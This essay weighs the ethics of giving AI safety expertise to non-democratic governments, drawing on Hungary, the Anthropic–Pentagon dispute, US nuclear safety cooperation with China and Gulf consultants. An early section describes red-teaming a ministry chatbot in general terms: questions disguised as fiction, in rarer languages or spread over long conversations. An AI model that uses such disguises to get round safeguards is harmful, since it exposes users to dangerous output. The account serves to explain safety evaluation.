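# The ethics and consequences of giving AI safety expertise to non-democratic governments

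## What counts as AI safety expertise and as serving a non-democratic government

AI safety expertise is knowledge of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Governments want it because they run AI systems and worry about other people's, and some of the governments that ask for it are not chosen in free elections. Helping them may prevent accidents that would hurt people well beyond their borders. It may also make a repressive government look respectable, or help it watch and silence its citizens. Experts disagree about when such help is worth giving, and it is hard to make progress on that disagreement when "help" can mean anything from publishing a paper to working in a ministry.

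Suppose an autocracy's interior ministry, which commands the police, runs a chatbot that citizens use to ask about passports, residence permits and how to report a theft. The ministry asks outside researchers to test whether users can trick the chatbot into giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for making a poison.

If the researchers agree and do the job well, fewer people will get such instructions from the chatbot. Risk reduction is the fall in expected harm from AI, to anyone, that the help causes, so it depends on what would have happened without the help. If the ministry's own engineers would have found the same holes a month later, the researchers can take credit for a month of protection, and for less than that if anyone can find the same instructions with a web search.

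The ministry may then announce that an international team has examined its chatbot. Legitimization occurs when a government becomes more accepted, by its citizens or by foreigners, because it appears alongside experts. The announcement is accurate, but it may also give readers a better opinion of the people who run the police, even though the test provided no evidence for that opinion.

Capability transfer occurs when the help increases what the government can do with AI, including surveillance, censorship or war. For example, engineers who work beside the testers learn to find odd phrasings that get past a filter, and they can use that skill equally well if the ministry later decides to block answers about a banned party.

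All of this depends a good deal on the terms of the job. A public certificate makes the ministry look far more respectable than a confidential test does, and its engineers learn more from the software that found the bad answers than from a list of them. We therefore can't say whether the researchers should help until we know what they would hand over and who would know about it. We also need these facts to judge whether they would be complicit, meaning that they would share the blame, if the police misused their work.

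### What safety experts do

Most of the work is fairly ordinary. Evaluators send a system hundreds or thousands of test questions, some direct and others disguised as fiction, translated into a less common language or spread over a long conversation. They record how often the system gives a harmful answer and which disguises worked. Developers can then use alignment training, which adjusts the model with examples of better and worse answers until it behaves as its developer or operator intends. In the example, the ministry is the operator, so the system would be trained to behave as the ministry intends.

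Other specialists set up monitoring, in which software or people check the system's conversations for signs of misuse. This is routine for a commercial coding assistant, but for an interior ministry's chatbot it gives the state a searchable record of what citizens ask it. Security specialists try to stop outsiders from stealing the model or those records. Incident responders plan who does what when something goes wrong, including who has the authority to switch the system off.

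An expert can provide any of these with very different degrees of involvement with the client. The table lists the possibilities roughly in order of how closely the help fits one government's needs and how much control that government gains over it.

| Service | In the ministry's case | What changes at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Public paper | Researchers publish a method for testing chatbots, and the ministry's engineers read it | Everyone gets the same help |
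| Scientific dialogue | Researchers and engineers discuss testing at a workshop | The ministry can ask questions, and can photograph the occasion |
| Confidential briefing | Researchers explain to officials in private how chatbots fail | Outsiders cannot check what the ministry learned |
| Paid advice | Researchers recommend a testing plan for a fee | The researchers have a reason to keep the client happy |
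| Testing | Researchers attack the chatbot and list its bad answers | The ministry gets findings about its own system |
| Joint research | Both sides develop new tests together | The ministry's staff learn to do the work themselves |
| Custom tools | Researchers build a filter or a monitoring system | The ministry keeps something that works after they leave |
| Employment | A researcher joins the ministry | The ministry sets the tasks |

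Serving a government here means deliberately helping it in any way, so the public paper barely qualifies unless it was written with the ministry in mind. Steps lower in the table tend to transfer more capability. Legitimization doesn't follow that order. A filmed handshake at an open workshop may raise a minister's standing more than a year of confidential testing. One step can also lead to another, because researchers who have just listed forty bad answers are the obvious people to ask for a filter that blocks them.

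### Which governments are non-democratic

A non-democratic government, or autocracy, is one whose power does not depend on free and fair multiparty elections. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that draws on the judgments of thousands of scholars and country experts, sorts regimes into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of expression and association, or fair enough voting, to count as democratic. An electoral democracy meets those conditions. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

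*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies, 35 of them closed, and 87 democracies, 31 of them liberal, at the end of 2025. The autocracies had 74% of the world's population. An expert who refused all work for non-democratic governments would therefore refuse to work for the governments of most of the world's people, including those of India and Indonesia.

The classification of some countries is also uncertain. Nord and colleagues place 13 democracies and 8 autocracies so close to the threshold that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side, so the true number of autocracies might be anywhere from 84 to 105. Indonesia is one of the uncertain cases.

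Even where the label clearly applies, it covers a wide range of governments. Russia, Singapore, Ukraine and India all count as electoral autocracies. V-Dem also classifies whole countries rather than the particular offices that experts work for. A weather service and an interior ministry under the same ruler get the same label, but they have little else in common to a safety researcher because the ministry can arrest people and the weather service can't.

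Hungary under Viktor Orbán, whose Fidesz party governed from 2010 to 2026, suggests why it matters which government office receives the expertise. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Authoritarian Innovation Inside the EU*, the Hungarian interior minister signed a framework agreement on law enforcement and security with his Chinese counterpart in February 2024, and it included capacity-building. About a year later, Hungary produced a plan for policing with facial recognition. The plan resembled a system that the Chinese company Huawei had built in Belgrade, which rights groups describe as a tool for tracking protesters and journalists. The sequence shows what an interior ministry may want from foreign expertise, though it does not prove that Chinese training produced the plan. A researcher who receives a request from an interior ministry should ask what the ministry wants before consulting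 the country's rating.

Elsewhere in the same state, officials could be fairly receptive. *Policy knowledge production in de-democratizing contexts* (Krizsán, Jezierska and Sörbom, 2025) draws on 53 interviews with people at think tanks in Hungary and in Poland, which had its own democratic decline between 2015 and 2023. One Hungarian interviewee said that heavily politicized areas were closed but others were much more open, and that officials there might accept criticism. A Polish interviewee said of officials, "The more technical a topic, the easier it was to attract them." These are only two people's impressions, but they are what one would expect, and chatbot testing is a highly technical topic. It is harder to judge from outside whether a ministry regards its chatbot as a technical matter or a political one.

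### How the boundary moved under Hungary's advisers

Scholars counted Hungary as a consolidated liberal democracy before 2010, but by 2021 it had become an electoral autocracy. Someone who started advising a Hungarian ministry in 2009 and stayed in the same role until 2021 would have gone from serving a democracy to serving an autocracy, and it would be difficult to say exactly when the change happened.

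Krizsán and Fekete (2025), in *Legitimising policy knowledge in autocratising contexts*, interviewed 23 leading figures at Hungarian think tanks in 2021 and 2022 and found that experts had split into a camp with access to the government and a camp without it. One interviewee without access recalled having old classmates in the ministries and in pro-government institutes, but said those contacts had disappeared by about 2013 or 2014.

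Some advice continued in secret. Mid-level officials would send drafts to outside experts for comment, and one of those experts said that "nothing in the file will indicate that we talked about it." This is an unusually pure case of the confidential briefing in the ministry example, because the government got whatever value the comments had but no public credit for consulting a critic.

Krizsán and colleagues heard from government critics that ministries often held official consultations after the political decision had been made, so attending lent the process respectability with little chance of changing the result. Some experts stopped going for that reason. Others kept going to put their objections on the record, and one Polish participant said he didn't want anyone to be able to ask later where he had been. Both choices seem defensible, and they rest on different guesses about who would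 look at the record and when.

These two studies are not fully independent, since they share at least some interviews, and most of the complaints come from people the government had shut out. There are also some accounts from insiders. Bence Balogh, an economist who resigned from the government-aligned institute Századvég, said that colleagues often did good professional work there but that the institute's task was to produce "scientific propaganda", according to Daily News Hungary. A researcher at another government-aligned think tank told Krizsán and Fekete that it passed on results even when the client disliked them. Both accounts can be true, because a minister can leave an honest study unpublished and still use the institute's name.

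A government often wants an expert mainly for their reputation. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholarship, researchers from organizations close to the Hungarian government appeared on state television as experts, and their academic credentials made the government's policies look sounder to a lay audience. But experts who are too close to a government lose the credibility that made them useful to it. This is one reason to expect an interior ministry to value outside researchers, especially foreign ones, above its own staff, even when its staff could run the same tests.

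Hungary's case changed again on 12 April 2026, when almost 78% of eligible Hungarians voted, a record since the first free elections in 1990, and the opposition party Tisza won a two-thirds majority, according to Visegrad Insight's *Political Economy of Péter Magyar’s Victory* (2026). The new government took office on 12 May. V-Dem's most recent label for Hungary is still "electoral autocracy", but it describes the end of 2025. The old government evidently did depend on elections to some degree, since voters removed it by a landslide, so the label probably obscured a real difference between Hungary and, say, Russia. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2026) expects the new government's success to depend partly on overcoming the resilience of the institutions it inherited.

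When a government changes, the state keeps the expertise its officials have gained. Training given to Hungarian officials in 2024 was serving a different government two years later. That is reassuring in Hungary's case, but much less so for someone training officials in a declining democracy, where the next government may be less democratic.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the US government

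The United States is still a democracy by V-Dem's measure, but Nord and colleagues moved it from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, its first fall from the top category in over 50 years. Their score for the legislature's ability to constrain the executive fell by a third in one year, while the electoral part of their index held steady. An expert whose only rule was to avoid working for autocracies could still have worked for the American government in early 2026.

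By then, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was providing services listed far down the table. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that it had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. He presented this work as a way to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries.

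According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but argued that these uses could undermine democratic values or exceeded what the technology can reliably do.

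On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth named Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. According to Gregory's *From oversight to coercion*, within hours the rival company OpenAI made a deal to supply the Pentagon.

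Courts have ruled both for and against the Pentagon. In August the federal judge Rita Lin struck down the blacklisting as unlawful retaliation against a critic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after declaring it a danger. In September a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a separate designation under a different statute. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is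 Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Part of the argument is about what "safety" means. Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, holds that American officials have been shifting the word from protecting the public toward making AI systems controllable by the state. He also describes the administration as following an authoritarian playbook, a much stronger claim than V-Dem makes. He is writing an opinion piece, and his evidence for the shift is largely his own reading of contracts and policy documents, so it would be rash to treat the trend as established. The two meanings do differ, though, since a model that cannot be used for mass surveillance is safer from a citizen's point of view but unreliable from that of a ministry that wants the surveillance. The difference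 came up at the appeals hearing in May. Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", while his colleague Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

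## American nuclear safety help to the Soviet Union, Pakistan and China

Decades before AI researchers, American nuclear weapons scientists had to decide whether to share safety expertise with rival governments. They knew how to prevent accidental and unauthorized detonations, and governments including the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan could have used this knowledge. The United States shared some of it and withheld the rest, and enough time has passed to examine the results.

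Much of the argument concerns the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without its code from arming a nuclear weapon. It protects against thieves and officers acting on their own, but not against a leader who has the code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, largely because it kept warheads at European bases where allied troops might have seized them.

The United States also had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet nuclear weapons. A missile fired by a mutinous Soviet colonel would kill as many Americans as one fired on Moscow's orders, and the president might retaliate before learning who had ordered the launch. A lock reduces that danger without increasing the missile's range or destructive power. It may still help the other side militarily, because generals who worry less about losing control of warheads can spread them among more units.

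Sharing the basic idea took very little effort. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. Soviet officials who read it could learn that such locks existed and that the Americans thought them worth the trouble, but it included no circuit diagrams. The speech was like the public paper in the interior ministry example, except that McNaughton had Soviet readers in mind. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is hard to say how much the speech contributed.

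### Why some safety devices are easier to share

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding proposes a reason why the United States shared some of this technology and not the rest. A country that wants its rival's weapons under firm control also wants to keep its own designs secret, and Ding argues that how much these aims conflict depends on how complex the safety device is.

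One country can share a simple device with another just by describing the idea. If one side says "put a combination lock on the arming circuit", the other side's engineers can design a lock for their own weapon, and neither side has to describe its warheads. Much of the skill behind a complex device is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with those who already have it rather than from a manual. To share it, engineers have to talk at length about real problems with real weapons. They will do that only with people they trust, and such trust usually takes years of contact. Ding's argument therefore predicts that even bitter enemies can share simple devices, but only scientists who know each other well will share complex ones.

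A warhead is one-point safe if an accident that sets off its conventional explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. Engineers achieve this through the weapon's design, so a foreign adviser would have to discuss that design to help. Advanced locks raise a similar problem when they are deep inside the warhead.

Two explanations are more familiar than Ding's. Leaders may refuse to help because their opponents at home would punish them for assisting an enemy, or because the help might improve the recipient's weapons or encourage other countries to build their own. The 1962 speech fits Ding's account better than the first explanation, because relations with Moscow had rarely been worse, although critics had little to attack in a speech that came with no aid. The speech is also compatible with the second explanation, because the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal.

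Russia got far more help after the Soviet Union dissolved. In the 1990s, American laboratories worked directly with Russian weapons institutes to secure warheads, nuclear material and facilities. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two sides worked as peers, since the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. Some of their physicists had already met through a joint committee on the properties of matter. Ding's explanation predicts this cooperation, but so do the rival explanations. Russia had little to learn about building bombs, and American politicians feared unsecured warheads more than appearing too lenient.

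The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since the September 2001 attacks on helping Pakistan, then under the military ruler Pervez Musharraf, to protect its nuclear arsenal. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment. American officials decided that the law did not let them share permissive action links, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might hide a switch for disabling their weapons. That suspicion supports Ding's argument, since a recipient that doesn't fully understand a device can't rule out a hidden function. But the legal objection would have stopped the transfer even if the Pakistanis had trusted the Americans.

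The three explanations predict the same outcome too often for these cases to distinguish between them. China is more informative because its weapons scientists had years of contact with American ones, and the cooperation still failed.

### The first visits to Los Alamos and Lop Nur

Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He helped create the program with China and later ran projects there from Stanford University, so in his July 2026 account he is partly judging his own work. He is also one of the few people who have seen both countries' weapons laboratories.

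Twelve Chinese scientists visited Los Alamos on 10 and 11 July 1978, on a tour of six American laboratories. One of them, the physicist Yang Fujia of Fudan University, gave a talk about analyzing the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people, even in China, knew that Yang had close ties to the country's nuclear weapons program. He became the program's main link to Los Alamos.

Six months later Harold Agnew, then the laboratory's director, met a Chinese physicist at a reception in Washington and told him that his own interest was "defense science". Agnew did not know that the man was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. The contact led to an invitation to China, and in 1982, after he had left Los Alamos, Agnew became the first Westerner to see the Lop Nur test site. He walked through the tunnels and took some rock cores home for Los Alamos to analyze.

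Agnew's Chinese hosts also asked him for help with permissive action links. He carried the request to Washington, where the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal argument was weaker than it would be for Pakistan, because the treaty mainly bars helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and it counts China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had obtained help with the locks from Russia instead.

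Less sensitive work went ahead, and from 1984 the Department of Energy trained Chinese specialists in safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material so that nobody can remove any unnoticed. By July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories, and they later built the core of China's safeguards system.

Chinese and American weapons scientists also kept visiting each other. Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb, came to Los Alamos in 1988. Americans were due to visit Lop Nur in return in 1989, but the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests delayed the trip until June 1990. Hecker records the delay but doesn't ask whether the visit, a year after the killings, helped the Chinese government regain acceptance abroad. The effect was probably small, because a trip to a closed test site attracts little publicity.

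Three of the five visitors in 1990 worked in or with American foreign intelligence, and Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists. Yanliang Pan, who is writing a companion history with Hecker, says that what such visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later let the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely. Safety cooperation therefore also gave the Americans intelligence, years before Congress accused China of using it for that purpose.

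### The laboratory program of the 1990s

Hecker first went to China in March 1994. He had just seen the turmoil in Russia's nuclear complex and feared that China's might be in a similar state. It wasn't, but he found "lax or non-existent" safety and security practices at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research center in Beijing. He and his colleagues also concluded that Chinese warheads were apparently not one-point safe and relied on careful handling, whereas American warheads had safety built into the design.

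The State Department approved contact between the weapons laboratories that July. In October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, home of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Their hosts talked openly, even about Tiananmen, and said that to improve safety they needed a few more nuclear tests before the coming test ban.

China conducted one of those tests on 7 October, during the week of the visit, without the guests' knowledge. Hecker cites later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that the test was meant to demonstrate the principles of more advanced warheads, a step toward putting several on one missile. A test in July 1996 did improve safety, by demonstrating an insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. The hosts' account was partly true, but even visitors who got on well with them had no way of knowing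 which parts were true.

The Chinese side listed eight possible topics, including lasers, shock waves, computational physics and the protection of nuclear material. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science because he thought it would build enough trust for the two sides to discuss warhead safety later. His plan relied on essentially the same mechanism that Ding describes.

Washington chose a narrower program, which the State Department limited to nonproliferation and safeguards. A committee from six parts of the government oversaw every contact. Many officials feared espionage and possible Chinese links to the weapons programs of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker complains that the laboratories lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists because of the restrictions. He may be right, but the restrictions also excluded the topics most useful for designing weapons.

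Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The main achievement was a week-long demonstration at the Beijing institute in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine guards, sensors and accounting into one system for protecting nuclear material. None of this required anyone to explain how a warhead works, and by Ding's standard it was the kind of help rivals can exchange fairly easily.

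### The Cox Report

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA a secret Chinese document containing design information on the W-88, the most advanced American warhead, which submarines carry. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, for reasons that remain unclear. In 1998 Congress set up a House committee under Christopher Cox to investigate missile and satellite technology, and that October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, the committee's members, from both parties, unanimously approved its report in December and released a declassified version on 25 May 1999.

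In the chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*, the committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads and that this had saved it years of work. The committee argued that China could not have developed modern warheads alone because it had carried out only 45 tests, compared with about 1,030 by the United States and 210 by France.

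The committee also said Chinese scientists used the laboratory exchanges to draw information out of their American colleagues, by showing how much they already knew and letting the Americans fill in the rest. In one case, Chinese scientists pressed a visiting lecturer from an American laboratory to solve a problem related to nuclear weapons. The lecturer knew the answer was classified and offered an analogy instead, then saw at once that the audience had understood it.

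The lecturer let the information slip, probably out of a wish to be helpful or at least polite, and nobody had to steal it. Personal trust, which Ding considers necessary for complex safety work, makes such slips more likely. It is difficult to know how often they happened, because the Clinton administration kept the committee's other examples classified.

One disclosure did lead to a conviction. In 1997 Peter Lee, a former Los Alamos physicist, pleaded guilty to telling Chinese weapons scientists in 1985 about classified work on inertial confinement, in which lasers set off tiny fusion explosions. The committee considered this information especially useful to a country that had given up full nuclear tests. Laser technology and inertial confinement fusion were also on the list of topics that Hecker's hosts gave him in 1994. He believed the two sides could cooperate on basic science without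 touching secrets, but Lee's case shows that some of the listed topics were close to classified work.

Critics found errors and exaggeration in the Cox Report. In the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, a member of the committee pointed out that the United States had deployed three neutron weapons, although the report said it had deployed none. He thought that mistake minor and objected more strongly to the sweeping opening charge of theft. Another member, Norm Dicks, admitted that the report was a "worst case assessment" (Carnegie Endowment, 1999). Scholars at the Stanford center that Hecker later joined judged some of its facts wrong and several of its conclusions unwarranted.

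American intelligence agencies had reached a more moderate conclusion a month before the public release. They found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its program (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2000). A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed and agreed with the assessment, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel*. According to Hecker's account of the findings, China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads, and its deployed missiles did not yet show any sign of the stolen data.

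The panel also urged the government to weigh the value of the laboratory contacts against their risks. The Cox committee had observed that nobody in the government had ever made a definitive assessment of this kind. Instead, American agencies and Congress discouraged the contacts, and China broke off all dealings with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. Los Alamos fired the scientist Wen Ho Lee, whom the government suspected of spying but never charged with it. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker has good reason to play down the affair, but he still calls Lee's security violations egregious.

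The collapse supports the political explanation. Trust between the scientists hadn't run out, since the man who had led the Chinese weapons academy in the 1990s still wanted to resume work with Los Alamos in 2004. But American officials now risked more by agreeing. Ding's argument helps to explain why the program began with accounting methods and had not reached warhead safety by 1999, but it doesn't by itself explain why even the accounting work with the weapons academy stopped.

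### Whether theft explains China's arsenal

Hecker accepts that Chinese spying helped, but he denies that it explains China's success. China tested a fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Soviet help had ended by then, and scientific exchange with the United States, which had broken off in 1949, did not resume until the 1970s. He describes China's tests in the 1990s as systematic preparation for the test ban. He also points to how much China built after American cooperation stopped. The weapons academy, whose facilities he had found primitive in 1994, now has 23,000 staff, and its graduate school had 1,266 students at the end of 2021.

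This makes it very hard to believe that China built a modern arsenal merely by copying. It is weaker evidence about the warheads in dispute, because the bombs of the 1960s were large and the Cox committee was concerned with the small warheads that China tested in the 1990s. A well-planned series of tests could have started from Chinese ideas, stolen ones or a mixture. Hecker himself says that nobody can work out from public information how much China gained from the stolen designs.

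He also argues that China will struggle to field warheads very different from those it tested in the 1990s, because it has little test data. If he is right, any stolen information used in those designs still matters today, and the dispute over how much there was is harder to dismiss as outdated. This doesn't show that the committee was right about the amount.

Hecker claims that China was more interested in how American laboratories worked than in the design of American weapons. In hindsight, he thinks Yang and his colleagues learned how the Americans trained people, checked computer codes against experiments and connected weapons work to university science. Chinese scientists returning from the United States brought back the same practices, and the weapons academy rebuilt itself on the American model.

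His reply to the charge of theft is fairly convincing, but it also means that China gained military capability from open and lawful contact. A security officer can check whether a visitor leaves with a classified drawing, but it is much harder to stop the visitor from noticing that the hosts test their codes properly, which the hosts would usually be proud to explain. An exchange that leaked no secrets could therefore have strengthened the Chinese program, though probably less than the thousands of Chinese students at American universities did.

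A safety feature can also have military value. Hecker describes insensitive explosives as a very important safety improvement. The Cox committee listed American information about them among China's acquisitions and noted that they suit warheads on mobile missiles. Because these explosives are less likely to detonate in an accident, they make it safer to move warheads by road, and moving warheads are harder for an enemy to destroy. Whether Americans should have welcomed this depends partly on whether a less vulnerable Chinese arsenal makes war less likely.

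### Talks after the laboratories stopped

In 2004 Hu Side, the former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that cooperation could resume if the American government wrote a letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Chinese scientists wanted the letter for the sake of their reputations, because the Cox Report had embarrassed them too. Their friends and relatives now believed their achievements were based on stolen work. No American official wanted to sign the letter, also out of concern for reputation. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, could get colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial".

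Cooperation continued with China's civilian institutes, and the weapons scientists found another way to cooperate through Stanford, where Hecker had moved in 2005. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes six workshops held in Beijing between June 2014 and October 2019. The first two covered smuggled nuclear material, "dirty bombs" that scatter radioactivity, and nuclear forensics, which traces material to its source. In the next two, participants invented attacks on a fictional city and then chose radiation detectors to stop them. The last two covered North Korea's weapons and how inspectors might verify their removal.

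The organizers chose these subjects partly to avoid sensitive technology. Brandt and Hecker reasoned that China could already build whatever security equipment it wanted, so it was more useful to discuss which threats to prepare for. Using a fictional city also avoided revealing real defenses. In Ding's terms, leaving out the hardware turned a complex problem into a simple one. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends a similar approach for AI, treating incident reporting and risk management as safer subjects than technical cooperation.

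The pandemic halted the Stanford workshops in 2020. By then the United States had restricted civilian nuclear exports to China, citing theft and possible military use. The most recent talks took place on 28 and 29 July 2026 at a nuclear security training center near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. Two Chinese organizations and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, hosted them. According to NTI (2026), the experts discussed using AI to detect intruders at nuclear sites, security for new types of reactor, and norms against attacking civilian nuclear facilities. Official cooperation on nuclear security had broken down, so the experts could only identify steps their governments might take.

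### How anyone could tell whether the help worked

Over sixty years, the Americans shared the idea of a coded lock and, with China, methods for tracking nuclear material, plans for guarding it and ways of analyzing terrorist threats. They withheld the locks themselves and any help with the internal safety of warheads. They also turned down a 1994 Chinese request to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the visit to Lop Nur.

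The best evidence of success comes from things people could count or inspect. Hecker reports that before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of 11 facilities that held radioactive material totaling seven million curies and removed thousands of radioactive sources from 13 sites. He has visited China some 40 times since 1994 and says the careless practices he saw on his first visit have changed dramatically. His testimony is useful because he knew the starting point and what to look for.

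Hecker is less consistent about the weapons sites, where a theft would be most dangerous. He writes that the Americans are not sure how much the defense complex adopted, because they lost direct contact after the Cox Report. Later he says he believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The second statement rests on an inference that the civilian institute passed on what it had learned to the defense complex. This is plausible, since the two worked together, but nobody from the American side has been able to check.

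It is also unclear what China would have done without American help. China had its own reasons to prevent thefts. It also joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, and Hecker says its work there was essential to improving its nuclear security. American help may have brought better security forward by several years, which would still be valuable, but Hecker does not estimate the difference it made.

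Compliance with export controls is easier to check, because other countries can often detect a forbidden sale. Pan credits American diplomacy and training with persuading China to stop nuclear sales outside international safeguards. But China also had a strong incentive to stop. After a Chinese company sold ring magnets to Pakistan without authorization, the United States demanded tighter controls in 1996 before it would let American firms sell nuclear technology to China. It would be hard to separate the effect of the training from that of the incentive.

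Pan points out that China now threatens to restrict rare earth exports to the United States through the export control system that American advisers helped it set up. The advisers did not intend this use, and in the 1990s they could have judged correctly that China needed to control dangerous exports without foreseeing that it would use the controls this way.

Brandt and Hecker admit that the success of the Stanford workshops is difficult to measure. They cite good attendance, repeated requests for more workshops and the efforts of Chinese colleagues to continue the project when official policy seemed to block it. These suggest that the participants valued the meetings, but don't show that smuggling radioactive material through a Chinese port is now harder. Someone could at least test that by sending a harmless radioactive source past the detectors.

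No comparable test exists for the locks. A government could prove to a rival that its locks work only by showing how they work, which might help the rival defeat them. The absence of accidents is also weak evidence that the locks work, since no country has ever suffered an unauthorized nuclear explosion, even before locks existed.

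## Foreign experts advising the Gulf monarchies

Foreign experts in the Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf usually work closely with their clients, whereas American nuclear scientists rarely got to see what China did with their help. Many live in the Gulf country they advise, meet ministers or even the ruler, and stay to carry out their own recommendations. They advise on areas including schools, roads, energy and economic policy. *All the King's Consultants*, by the political scientist Calvert Jones, puts the region's consulting market at more than $2.8 billion in 2017, with Saudi Arabia accounting for almost half.

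*Adviser to the King* (Jones 2019) tests the common beliefs that these experts make a government's decisions more rational and the government itself more legitimate. Jones considers a decision rational if officials define the problem clearly, investigate it and compare several solutions before choosing one, even if the decision turns out badly. She measures legitimacy as public support for the government and its policies. A ruler could get one benefit without the other, by following good advice that citizens resent, or by impressing citizens with the hiring of experts but ignoring their advice.

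Many Gulf rulers hold both beliefs. Sheikh Saud bin Saqr Al Qasimi, who rules one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), told Jones that hiring the world's top experts shows citizens that their rulers take problems seriously.

Jones spent 19 months in the region between 2009 and 2017 to study decisions. She interviewed more than 65 advisers and watched some of them with rulers at palace events. Most of her evidence concerns school reform. She also ran three survey experiments in Kuwait to study public support.

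### How advisers lose their candor

Advisers tend to be most frank at the start. Tony Blair Associates, the former British prime minister's consultancy, wrote what one interviewee called a "scathing report" for the emir of Kuwait, and an early McKinsey report on Bahrain's schools embarrassed the government. New advisers also collect data that officials have never seen in one place. One adviser said that what he and his colleagues heard from teachers, parents and students often differed from what the rulers told them, and that the rulers seldom consulted anyone outside their own circle.

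Advisers become less frank as they learn how easily they can lose their jobs. When a curriculum expert in the UAE asked her boss why her contract had suddenly ended, he told her only that "someone" had wanted her visa revoked. Advisers also take the blame when a reform goes badly. When Qatar's redesign of its schools went wrong, people called it the "RAND reform", after the American research institute that had helped with it. A RAND expert said that his team had only presented options and the leadership had chosen among them.

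A ruler who dislikes one team's advice can easily find another. In Bahrain, the prime minister, the crown prince and the education minister competed over school reform using rival teams of experts. A consultant in Saudi Arabia described colleagues who give their opinion on the first day, hear that the client wants something else, and keep quiet because they know someone will replace them if they don't.

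Few foreign advisers lie outright, although a former consultant in Abu Dhabi admitted to having once "made up some performance indicators". More often an adviser mentions a problem once and drops it, puts a serious warning on a cheerful slide about "challenges and opportunities", or softens a failure by describing similar problems back home. Each statement may be true, but a ruler who hears only these mild versions can't tell the adviser's minor worries from the serious ones.

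The consequences are clearest in how rulers set deadlines. A senior education adviser in the UAE wrote a plan to reform all the country's schools in seven years. He returned from vacation to find that the education minister had cut it to five years, and by the second day Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, had cut it to three. The adviser had misgivings but went along. When another expert ended a presentation with a gentle warning that no other country had reformed its schools without a great deal of time, the officials replied enthusiastically that the UAE would be the first.

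Advisers can refuse to go along with what officials want. The consultant in Saudi Arabia described officials who wanted to reduce energy consumption without raising prices and would not accept that this was impossible. Some experts leave at that point, the consultant said, but most develop mathematical models and bill for a few thousand hours, which pleases the minister without producing a real plan.

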